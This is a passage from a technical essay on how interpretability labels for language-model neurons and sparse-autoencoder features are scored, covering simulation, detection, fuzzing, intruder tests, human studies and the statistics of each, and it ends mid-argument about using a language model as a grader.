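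The grader might also find a theme in almost any list, because language models are good at connecting words and the label already suggests a connection. Guide Labs derived the labels of the discovered concepts from the same tokens, so for those concepts the grader may only be agreeing with an earlier reading of the list. However, the grader in Liu and Deng's study rejected most of the features that had failed their tests, though deciding yes or no about five tokens is a different task from rating a labelled list from 0 to 10.

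Guide Labs could distinguish between these explanations by grading lists whose quality it controls. It could make shuffled lists by drawing each of 18 tokens from a different concept, then label and grade them in the usual way. It could also replace 3, 6 or 9 of the tokens in good lists with unrelated ones. In another test, it could show the grader one list from a known concept and one from a discovered concept, without labels, and ask which is crisper.

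| Explanation | Grades of shuffled lists | Effect of replacing tokens | Known against discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | far below 7 | grades fall steeply | about even |
| Compressed scale | a little below 7 | grades fall slightly | one group clearly wins |
| A theme in any list | 7 to 8 | grades hardly change | about even |

An even result in the direct comparison could mean either that the groups are equally crisp or that the grader can't tell good lists from bad ones. Grading the shuffled lists shows which explanation is right. Grading the shuffled lists with and without labels would also show how much of the score comes from the label.

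*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons instead of ratings. Its method assigns each token to one vector from a learned list, where each vector represents a concept. Language models ranked its concepts first in 66.7 percent of comparisons with other methods. Ranking prevents graders from bunching their scores in a narrow part of a scale, but it doesn't measure absolute quality, since a concept can rank first and still be muddled.

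These tests would require little grading compared with the more than 130,000 concepts Guide Labs has already graded. If grades have a standard deviation of about one point within each group, grading 100 shuffled lists and 100 ordinary ones would give the difference between their averages a standard error of 0.14, small enough to detect a drop of half a point.

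## Scoring a label by what it predicts

A rubric grade records whether a label seems to fit a list of tokens. A stricter test checks whether the label predicts where the feature fires. For example, a feature labelled "British spellings" should fire on "colour" but not on "table". A grader reads the label and some text and predicts where the feature fires, and the score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations.

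### Simulation

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known version, simulation, in 2023. They used it to label single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron fires strongly, with each token's activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a label.
2. A language model acting as the simulator reads the label and a set of passages without activations. It predicts an activation for every token.
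3. The score is the Pearson correlation between true activations *a* and predicted ones *â*, over all tokens of all passages together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 on "the", "grey", "colour" and "is". A simulator given the label "British spellings" predicts 0, 5, 5 and 0. The correlation is only 0.58 because "grey" is also a British spelling but the feature doesn't fire on it. Doubling the predictions would leave the correlation at 0.58, so this score measures the pattern of activations but not their absolute size.

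*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the early labels failed to capture what the vast majority of neurons did, although more than 1,000 neurons had labels with a correlation of at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Pooling all the tokens makes the score harder to interpret. Some test passages are chosen because they activate the neuron strongly and others are chosen at random, so a simulator can get a positive score just by telling the two groups apart. Suppose one passage has activations of 8, 0, 0, 0 and another has four zeros. A simulator that predicts 1 for every token of the first passage and 0 for every token of the second scores 0.38, even though its predictions don't distinguish the token that activates the neuron from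 the others in its passage.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two sources of credit with an identity:

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\; r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w$$

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation $r_b$ compares the passages' average activations, and $r_w$ compares tokens after subtracting those averages. In the example, the whole score comes from the first term. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Chen calculated that a simulator given each passage's true average, but no information about individual tokens, would score 0.288, compared with 0.160 for the GPT-4 simulator. A label can fairly get credit for identifying the right passages if it names their subject, but a pooled score of 0.2 doesn't show that it can identify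 the right tokens.

### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues wanted to label millions of SAE features, so they replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the grader reads the label and a passage and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the grader answers whether they are examples of what the label describes. The marked tokens activate the feature in positive items, while negative items use marked tokens from text where the feature is inactive.

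Fuzzing can catch errors that detection misses. If a feature fires on the word "colour" and the test passages happen to be travel writing, the label "seaside holidays" could pass detection but would fail fuzzing, because "colour" does not refer to seaside holidays.

Both tests can use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of item:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{feature fires}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{feature does not fire})\big)$$

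The first probability is the sensitivity, or recall, and the second is the specificity. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports the two separately, which shows whether a label's errors are false negatives or false positives.

### SAEBench's fourteen sequences

Some benchmarks use plain accuracy instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, one of which is a form of detection. The benchmark samples 1,000 features from each SAE, and a language model writes a label for each feature from sequences with the active tokens marked. GPT-4o-mini then uses the label to predict which of 14 unmarked, shuffled sequences activate the feature. Ten of these are random, two are among those that activate the feature most, and two are "importance-weighted", or chosen with probability proportional to their activation. The score is the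 share of correct predictions.

If none of the ten random sequences activates the feature, a grader that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71 percent, whatever the label. An average score of 85 percent is therefore less than halfway from that baseline to a perfect score. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always answering "no", and precision and recall show what kind of mistake the label causes. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct.

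| Grader's answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.71 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |
| Finds 2 of the 4 active sequences, no false alarms | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Finds all 4, with 2 false alarms | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The last two graders have the same accuracy, but one's label was probably too narrow and the other's too broad. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability scores have often distinguished poorly between SAE designs. In SAEBench, the narrow range between 71 and 100 percent may be part of the reason.

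### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Balanced accuracy also has a weakness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) proposed two sanity checks for metrics. One deletes many of the correct positives from a concept's annotations, and the other adds many wrong ones. A useful metric's score should fall in both cases, but the scores of many common metrics hardly changed.

For example, suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages. A perfect label picks out exactly those 100, a narrow one picks out 50 of them, and a broad one picks out all 100 plus 100 others. The table includes the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

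| Metric | Perfect label | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| F1 score | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy barely falls for either fault. Recall does not fall when the label is too broad, nor does precision when it is too narrow. Balanced accuracy falls by only half a point out of 100 for the broad label, even though half of that label's positive predictions are wrong, because 100 false alarms are few compared with 9,900 inactive passages. Only the F1 score and the correlation clearly penalise both faults.

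The correlation loses this advantage when the test set contains a far larger share of active passages than ordinary text. If a test uses the feature's 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, the broad label will produce one false alarm on average, and its correlation will be about 0.99. Most label tests are built this way because ordinary text contains hardly any active passages, so they detect labels that are too narrow much better than labels that are too broad.

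In a related argument in 2023, Huang and colleagues treated a label as a claim that a neuron fires on all texts about some concept and on no others, then looked for both kinds of counterexample. Even the OpenAI labels with the highest simulation scores had high error rates by this standard. A tester can find false positives by writing text that fits the label and checking whether the feature fires. For the label "British spellings", the text could include "organise", "grey" and "catalogue". A random passage is unlikely to expose such an error because it probably won't contain any of these words.

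### Labels written from the strongest examples

Labels are usually written by a language model that sees mostly the passages with the highest activations, which makes both faults more likely. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. "The *Titanic*" would be an excellent label for the top examples but a poor one for the rest. Cammarata regards the weaker activations as sensible offshoots of one idea, which is a point in favour of the concept. The label is still too narrow, and a test that samples mostly strong activations won't show this.

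In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a more serious problem while studying BERT, an early language model from Google. The top examples for a neuron could suggest one simple idea in one dataset and a different one in another. The researchers attributed this partly to the data, since common text datasets cover only a narrow range of possible sentences.

For example, suppose a feature fires on both month names and camera brands. Its top examples would all be dates in news articles, but "Nikon" and "Canon" in product reviews. Either dataset would produce a clear label that passed simulation, detection and fuzzing, as long as the test passages came from the same dataset. Testing the label on the other dataset would show that it was incomplete.

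Labels can also fail because they are based on only part of a passage. Cammarata reports that some activations of the *Titanic* neuron seemed unrelated to its main function, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

### High scores without the label

A label test should be impossible to pass without reading the label. Chen checked whether fuzzing meets this standard, using stored results from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The results covered 1,001 test runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small. The language models that graded these runs averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that ignored the label and only counted the marks in each passage reached 0.969.

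The rule works because the software marks positives and negatives differently. In a positive, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum, which gives 1.9 marks on average. For negatives, it takes the average number of tokens per positive with any activation, rounds up, and marks that many tokens in each negative, which gives 3.6 marks on average. In one run, every positive had one mark and every negative had two, so counting the marks classified all 25 passages correctly.

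Chen's rule has some advantage because it is given the number of marks that the negatives carry. A version that uses only the unlabelled marks in a run scored 0.902 on 500 new GPT-2 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The same comparison on only 27 runs from Gemma-2-2B was inconclusive.

These results don't prove that the graders were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the test so that positives and negatives had the same distribution of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the balanced accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original graders, changed by only 0.001. That grader evidently didn't depend on the shortcut. Still, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on the original test isn't, on its own, evidence for a label, because one can score higher without any label.

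Shortcuts can also raise simulation scores. Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91 percent of the active ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 elsewhere gets an average correlation of 0.732. When Chen cut new 64-token passages at random positions, the rule's score fell to 0.003. On these passages, a commercial model called Jev, which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Both simulators therefore use the label, and shuffling the labels is an easy way to show it.

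It is less clear whether the shortcuts have changed any published ranking. Jev's scores on the old and new passages ranked 49 features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen's planned test for harm to the ranking found none. But that test also found no harm in 200 trials in which Chen had planted a shortcut for half of the features, so its negative result is weak evidence that the ranking is sound. Chen recommends reporting every published score alongside the best score that a rule can get without using the label.

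### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a recent paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes ambitious use of these tests to argue that single neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers have assumed. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its neurons on each token. AI agents experiment on a neuron and write a description of it, and several tests then measure what the description predicts.

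In the detection test, a grader with the description can tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is a strong result for neurons, given the 2023 figures, but random text is an easy comparison. If the 5 percent error rate applies equally to both kinds of text and a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, then in 100,000 passages the grader would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others. Fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right. The description identifies the neuron's subject but is not precise enough to predict from text alone when the neuron will fire.

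The simulation test scores a description by its effect on the model instead of by correlation. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues replace the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which reverses 73 percent of the damage that could be reversed. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the model's loss by 10 units and at most 8 could be reversed, the simulated activations would reverse about 5.8. An advantage over correlation is that errors count in proportion to how much they matter to the model.

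In the third test, input synthesis, a language model uses the description to write new text that should activate the neuron. These texts activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because the text is new, a high activation is good evidence that the description doesn't fit the top examples only by coincidence. It is weaker evidence that the description is complete. Someone who knew only that the imaginary feature above fires on month names could get a very high activation by writing a text full of months, without discovering that the feature also fires on camera brands.

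Tigges and colleagues address completeness by sorting a neuron's activations into modes, which are the distinct roles the neuron has in the model's computation. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then group similar cases. Most neurons have a single mode or one whose effects dominate the others. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for one in twenty of its activations, the label "Colorado" could miss all of them and still have a recall of 95 percent. The evaluation therefore also includes mode classification, which tests descriptions at the level of individual modes. The study uses random directions as a baseline, because an agent that searches hard enough might find a few neat roles for any direction.

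The results apply mainly to strong activations, above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that these figures come from one model, and measures 23 others with the same limit on the rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model, which runs all its neurons on every token, had to keep 21.5 percent of its activations, and the smallest had to keep 37.9 percent. In such models, a description that covers only the top few percent of activations leaves out more of what the model uses.

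Another objection is to testing descriptions on ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability matters most for surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions should be tested on unusual inputs. The suggestions include random gibberish, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, system prompts, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. This is a safety-relevant form of the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. An auditor who relies on the label "Colorado" needs to know whether it still holds in a malicious prompt, and high accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show this. The objection doesn't show that the descriptions fail on unusual inputs, only that ordinary text is the wrong place to look for the failures an auditor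 cares about.

### People as simulators

Simulation scores are meant to indicate whether a person could use the label, so it makes sense to give people the same task. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs trained on image models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and captioned each patch with a captioning model. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature and wrote a label. It then predicted the activation of every patch in ten more images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. As in the original method, the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

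The human comparison covered two features, one for branches and one for water. Sixteen people looked at images, described the concept in their own words and then predicted activations on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Feature | Language model's score | Average human score | Standard deviation among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Across 14 images, the human and model scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The other six images didn't activate the feature, which leaves the correlation undefined. The interval is wide, including both weak and very strong correlations.

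Each data point in the comparison is an image, so the result suggests that people and the model find the same images easy or hard. The study has only two features, too few to show that simulation scores rank features as people would. Chiaburu and colleagues do have good evidence that the method uses the images' content. When they shuffled the patch captions, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01.

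### Predictable features without a single concept

A plausible label can get a good rubric grade and still predict a feature's activations poorly. A grader who reads "colour", "flavour" and "organise" will probably accept the label "British spellings", but if the feature fires mostly on recipes, the label will fail detection. The test is most informative for labels based on promoted tokens, such as Guide Labs' labels for discovered concepts, because the feature's activations weren't used to write them. Such a label may fail without being wrong, though. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a feature that fires on business competition and promotes words about war. The label "war" would fail detection even though it describes the feature's output well.

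A high score doesn't show that a feature represents one idea, because a label can accurately describe a mixture of ideas, as Negation Meets Commerce does. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in a small Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Its automated interpretability score was 0.93, the highest of the three that the study illustrates. Heap and colleagues also found that SAEs for networks with random weights can score close to SAEs for trained networks.

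Chiaburu and colleagues compared simulation scores with a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. The two did not appear to correlate across 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. Both scores have weaknesses, and errors in the captions could hide a relation between them. Still, we would expect this result if how predictable a feature is had little to do with how unified its concept is.

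Tests of when a feature fires also fail to measure its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the token "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Someone who knew only the contexts might well conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts, although it promotes the same name in both.

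## What people can recognise

When a label predicts a feature's activations poorly, the problem may be the feature or the label. Intruder detection avoids this ambiguity because it needs no label. A judge sees several items that belong to a concept and one that does not, and tries to pick out the intruder. A judge who can do this reliably must recognise a pattern in the other items, even without being able to name it.

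### Word intrusion in topic models

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the word intrusion task for topic models. People see a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, which they have to find. The intruder has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so it does not stand out just because it is rare. In the paper's example, most people quickly pick "apple" out of "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". For "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", they can only guess, and have a one in six chance of being right.

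A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of judges who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k)$$

Here *S* is the number of judges, $i_{k,s}$ is the word that judge *s* picks for topic *k*, and $\omega_k$ is the real intruder. Eight paid online workers judged each topic.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted unseen text best, but people found its intruders least often. Across all the models, precision tended to fall as prediction improved, so better prediction did not make topics more interpretable. The task may partly explain this result, because when two topics are closely related, an intruder from one may nearly fit the other,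 which makes the test harder without making either topic worse.

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, tested judges on topics from philosophy of science journals. The judges found intruders less often when the intruder resembled the topic's words, but the correlation was only −0.145, and correcting for this resemblance did not change the ranking of the six types of model.

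One bad word can ruin a topic's score. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and 87.5 percent of judges picked "taxis" as the intruder. But the model had assigned "taxis" to the topic, so these answers counted as wrong and the topic scored close to zero, even though the other four words clearly go together. Month Names could do equally badly if a test showed "Nikon" with four months.

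### Finding the passage that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to SAE features. They used passages of 32 tokens instead of single words, because many features fire on several tokens in a passage. Each prompt has four passages that activate the feature and an intruder that activates only other features. Marks show the activating tokens in the four passages, and the intruder has about as many marks on random tokens. The four activating passages come from the same decile of the feature's activation range.

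Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent.

Some of those correct answers must have been lucky. If a judge recognises the pattern with probability *q* and otherwise guesses among *m* items, the expected accuracy is

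$$\text{accuracy} = q + \frac{1-q}{m}$$

With five passages, an accuracy of 65 percent corresponds to recognising the pattern 56 percent of the time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task with 50 prompts per feature. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and were mostly lower. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring, since it suggests that the model does not rely on patterns too convoluted for people to see. But the choice of model matters, since the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27 percent of the time. The human judges were experts who had designed the test, so people without that experience might score lower and agree less with Claude.

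Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but stayed above chance. For the most recognisable features, it remained above 75 percent even in the weakest deciles. In a variation on the task, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile. A larger Llama model found a passage from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51 percent of the time. When it had to find a strong passage among four weak ones, its accuracy fell as low as 13 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Perhaps the strong passage looked like the clearest example of the feature, so the model picked one of the weak ones. If most features meant the same thing at every strength, both results would be close to 20 percent.

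### What a few trials can establish

The human judges saw only about 10 to 20 prompts per feature, and sometimes as few as eight. The probability of getting at least *k* of *n* prompts right by guessing is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.2^{\,j}\, 0.8^{\,n-j}$$

The table gives the lowest score that guessing would reach less than 5 percent of the time. It also gives the 95 percent confidence interval for a feature's true accuracy when the judge gets 70 percent of the prompts right.

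| Prompts | Lowest score unlikely from guessing | True accuracy if the score is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 right (50%) | 35% to 93% |
| 20 | 8 right (40%) | 46% to 88% |
| 50 | 16 right (32%) | 55% to 82% |

Seven correct answers out of ten are therefore good evidence that the judge recognised something, but they don't measure precisely how recognisable the feature is, since the true accuracy could be 40 percent or 90 percent.

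Luck matters more when researchers search a large dictionary for its best features. If a judge guessed on ten prompts for each of 100,000 features, about 3,300 would score at least 50 percent, but only about eight would score at least 80 percent. A high threshold, or a second round of prompts for the features that pass, would remove most of those that scored well by chance.

Averages over many features are much more reliable. If all 56 features had a true accuracy of 65 percent, testing each on ten prompts would put about 9 percent of them above 80 percent and fewer than 1 percent below 30 percent. The observed shares were a third and a seventh, so the features do differ in accuracy. The results for separate deciles also hold only as averages across features, because a person saw one or two prompts per decile for any one feature. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that comparing whole topic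 models requires at least fifteen judges per topic, nearly twice as many as Chang and colleagues used.

### Patterns that are not one concept

A feature can pass an intruder test even if it mixes two concepts. Suppose a judge sees "hasn", "weren", "stores", "consumers" and "affordable" from the concept Negation Meets Commerce, with "guitar" as the intruder. The judge can see two groups and pick "guitar" because it fits neither. In random draws of five of the concept's 18 tokens, 69 percent contain at least two tokens from each group. In another 28 percent, one token is alone in its group, so a judge could mistake it for the intruder.

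Prouteau and colleagues' topic word mixing test would catch this. Judges see eight words, either the top eight from one topic or the top four from each of two similar topics, and say whether they see one topic or two. Half of the words are in bold, and in a mixed set the bold words all come from the same topic. With the contractions in bold, most people would surely say that Negation Meets Commerce is two topics. Judges agreed less on this task than on word intrusion (a multi-judge kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.69), partly because Prouteau and colleagues chose the most similar topics to mix.

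A judge may also succeed by recognising something simpler than the concept of interest. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used intruder detection on a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw stretches of protein with the activating amino acids highlighted and found the intruder in 34.3 percent of 5,640 trials. A rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3 percent. The rule also reached 50 percent on 16 of the 17 features where Claude did. A shared amino acid is a real pattern, but these results are weak evidence that Claude recognised what the amino acids do in the protein.

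Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that contain the same amino acid. For a feature that detects British spellings, the equivalent would be to hide "color" or "organize" among British-spelled words. These intruders test whether the judge noticed the spelling, whereas picking out "table" would show only that the judge noticed some difference.

Low scores can also be misleading. On 20 features known to detect particular amino acids, Claude scored 17 percent when limited to 16 tokens per answer and 97 percent when limited to 512.

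### The Atlas study

Madsen and colleagues tested people's ability to name concepts as well as recognise them. They wanted to know whether people recognise the ideas that the names in the Atlas library describe, since a language model wrote those names. Their evidence for each concept was a list of "lifted words", which are words that are unusually common in passages with that concept. The lift of a word *w* for a concept *c* is

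$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

Suppose 1,000 of a million passages are about tropical storms. "Cyclone" appears in 300 of these and in 3,000 passages overall, so its lift is 0.3/0.003 = 100. If a misspelling appears in only one passage, and that passage is about tropical storms, its lift is 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000. Madsen and colleagues therefore excluded very rare words.

In phase 1, nine people saw only the lifted words. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how well its words formed a recognisable concept. The sample had 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest branches of a library classification and ten from the remaining branches. The study collected 303 responses, with a median of three people per concept.

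The average coherence rating was 3.52. People gave a 4 or 5 in 55 percent of responses, a 3 in 27 percent, and a 1 or 2, meaning that the words were incoherent or noisy, in 17 percent. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, which is roughly the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between concepts. The mean of three such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.69 by the standard formula for averaging, which is enough to describe the sample but not to settle whether a particular concept is coherent.

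In phase 2, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same lifted words. The candidates were the Atlas label, two names people had written in phase 1, and two distractors. The taxonomy distractor was the name of a nearby concept in the library classification, and the embedding distractor was the name of another concept with a similar embedding. When only one human name was available, a deliberately generic filler replaced the other. The raters did not know where any name came from and never rated their own. They gave 1,025 ratings for 34 concepts.

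| Candidate | Ratings | Average fit (1–5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas label, written by a language model | 205 | 3.98 | 1.04 |
| Name written by a person | 402 | 3.50 | 1.17 |
| Embedding distractor | 205 | 2.72 | 1.30 |
| Taxonomy distractor | 205 | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Filler | 8 | 1.62 | 1.06 |

The raters did not accept every plausible name. They also preferred the model's names to names written by other people. In paired comparisons, they chose the Atlas label over a human name with probability 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66).

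This doesn't prove that the model is better at naming, because it may have had better evidence. The model wrote its labels from 50 to 100 representative tags per concept, while people had only the lifted words. However, the raters judged every name against the lifted words, which should have favoured the people.

The model's advantage was 0.22 points for the least coherent lists and more than 0.5 for the others. Madsen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's labels describe real structure and don't just sound plausible. But when a list is noisy, raters have little reason to prefer any name, so the gap would probably shrink whether or not the labels describe real structure.

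The average coherence of 3.52 describes the sample better than it does the library, because science makes up 38 percent of the library but only a tenth of the sample. If science lists averaged 3.0 and the rest 3.58, the overall average would be 3.52 for the sample but 3.36 for the library.

Madsen and colleagues say that the study validates their labelling method, but that individual concepts may still need checking. They add that some word lists were ambiguous, that annotators may have lacked expertise in some subjects, and that nobody rated the names against the full source texts. The lifted words come from annotated text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study tests the library before the model learned anything from it. Madsen and colleagues also cite the study to support using a language model as a grader, which requires a further inference.

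### Naming, rating and finding intruders

Naming a concept from scratch is the most demanding of the three tasks because nothing suggests the answer, and the names are hard to score. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of image models with about 440 participants, scored them by the average cosine similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. This score rises with agreement, but people can agree on a wrong description.

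Ratings are quicker and can express degrees, but they depend more on what the rater has been told. Crowdworkers in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) rated a concept's consistency and clarity while looking at a summary of it, which may have suggested a theme. To make raters commit to an interpretation, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had them write an explanation of the feature, if they could find one, and mark it as interpretable, uninterpretable or maybe interpretable. The raters did not know which sparse autoencoder the feature came from.

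Even experts can misjudge features. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which two researchers judged 30 features from each autoencoder, warns that raters may be too confident about features with several meanings and may miss abstract ones.

Small samples are another problem. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) found three SAE designs similarly interpretable after five people each rated one feature from each of 81 SAEs. That gives 135 ratings per design, enough to reveal a large difference between designs, but only five per SAE. Studies with people are also fairly rare in this field, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

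Ratings and intruder detection often agree. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) reports that Lau and colleagues found a strong correlation between them in 2014. But Hoyle and colleagues, who used both, found topics on which they differ widely:

| Some of the topic's words | Average rating (1–3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 6mo, earns, otc, qtr, outst | 1.60 | 77% |
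| bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen, broker | 2.00 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, board_of_directors | 2.60 | 23% |
| city, mayor, officials, county, governor | 2.53 | 100% |

The abbreviations in the first row meant little to the raters, but an ordinary word would stand out among them. The third topic comes from death notices. People rated its words as related, but many may have chosen "board_of_directors" as the intruder, just as many chose "taxis". Intruder detection is therefore better evidence that people can tell a concept's items from other items than that they understand the concept.

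Human accuracy at finding intruders also differs from scores on tests that use a label to predict activations. In Paulo and Belrose's study, it had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Some of the difference must come from poor labels, and some from features that people recognise but find hard to describe.

### Concepts that lay judges miss

All of these tasks can fail when the judge lacks the necessary knowledge. The words "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker" make sense together to anyone who reads property listings in the *New York Times*, but only 23 percent of crowdworkers found the intruder in that topic, barely more than the 17 percent expected from guessing. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from their texts because early versions of the task required too much encyclopedic knowledge. This made the test fairer but left out concepts that consist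 mostly of names.

Language causes similar problems. Suppose a feature promotes the Polish month names "luty", "marzec", "kwiecień" and "sierpień", and the intruder is "widelec", which means "fork". A Polish speaker will find it at once, but most English speakers will have to guess, even though the feature is as coherent as one for English months. With the Finnish months "tammikuu", "helmikuu", "maaliskuu" and "huhtikuu", an English speaker who doesn't know that the words are months could still easily spot the intruder "haarukka", also "fork", because it lacks the ending "-kuu".

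One solution is to choose judges who know the subject. Prouteau and colleagues hired philosophy students, but their results still differed from an automatic coherence score based on word counts. The students were least accurate on word intrusion for Top2Vec (69 percent), the type of model with the highest coherence, and most accurate for BERTopic (90 percent), which had the second-lowest coherence. Lack of expertise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between people and automatic scores.

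When experts are unavailable, judges can at least report whether they know the words, which helps researchers separate unfamiliar concepts from incoherent ones. Whether unfamiliarity counts against a feature depends on who will use it. A Polish-speaking auditor could use the month feature directly, while an English-speaking one would need a label or a translation.

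## Whether a language model measures what its rubric names

Steerling-8B has about 130,000 concepts, too many for several people to evaluate each one, so Madsen and colleagues use their human study to justify having a language model do part of the evaluation. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5 on their known concept alignment metric, which grades how well labels match promoted tokens. The meaning of this score depends on how closely the grader's ratings resemble those people would give.

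### The argument for the grader

Madsen and colleagues call their reasoning a validation chain. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People recognise concepts in lists of words associated with them.
2. People endorse the Atlas labels as names for those lists.
3. A language model can therefore rate, at scale, how well a concept's tokens match its label.

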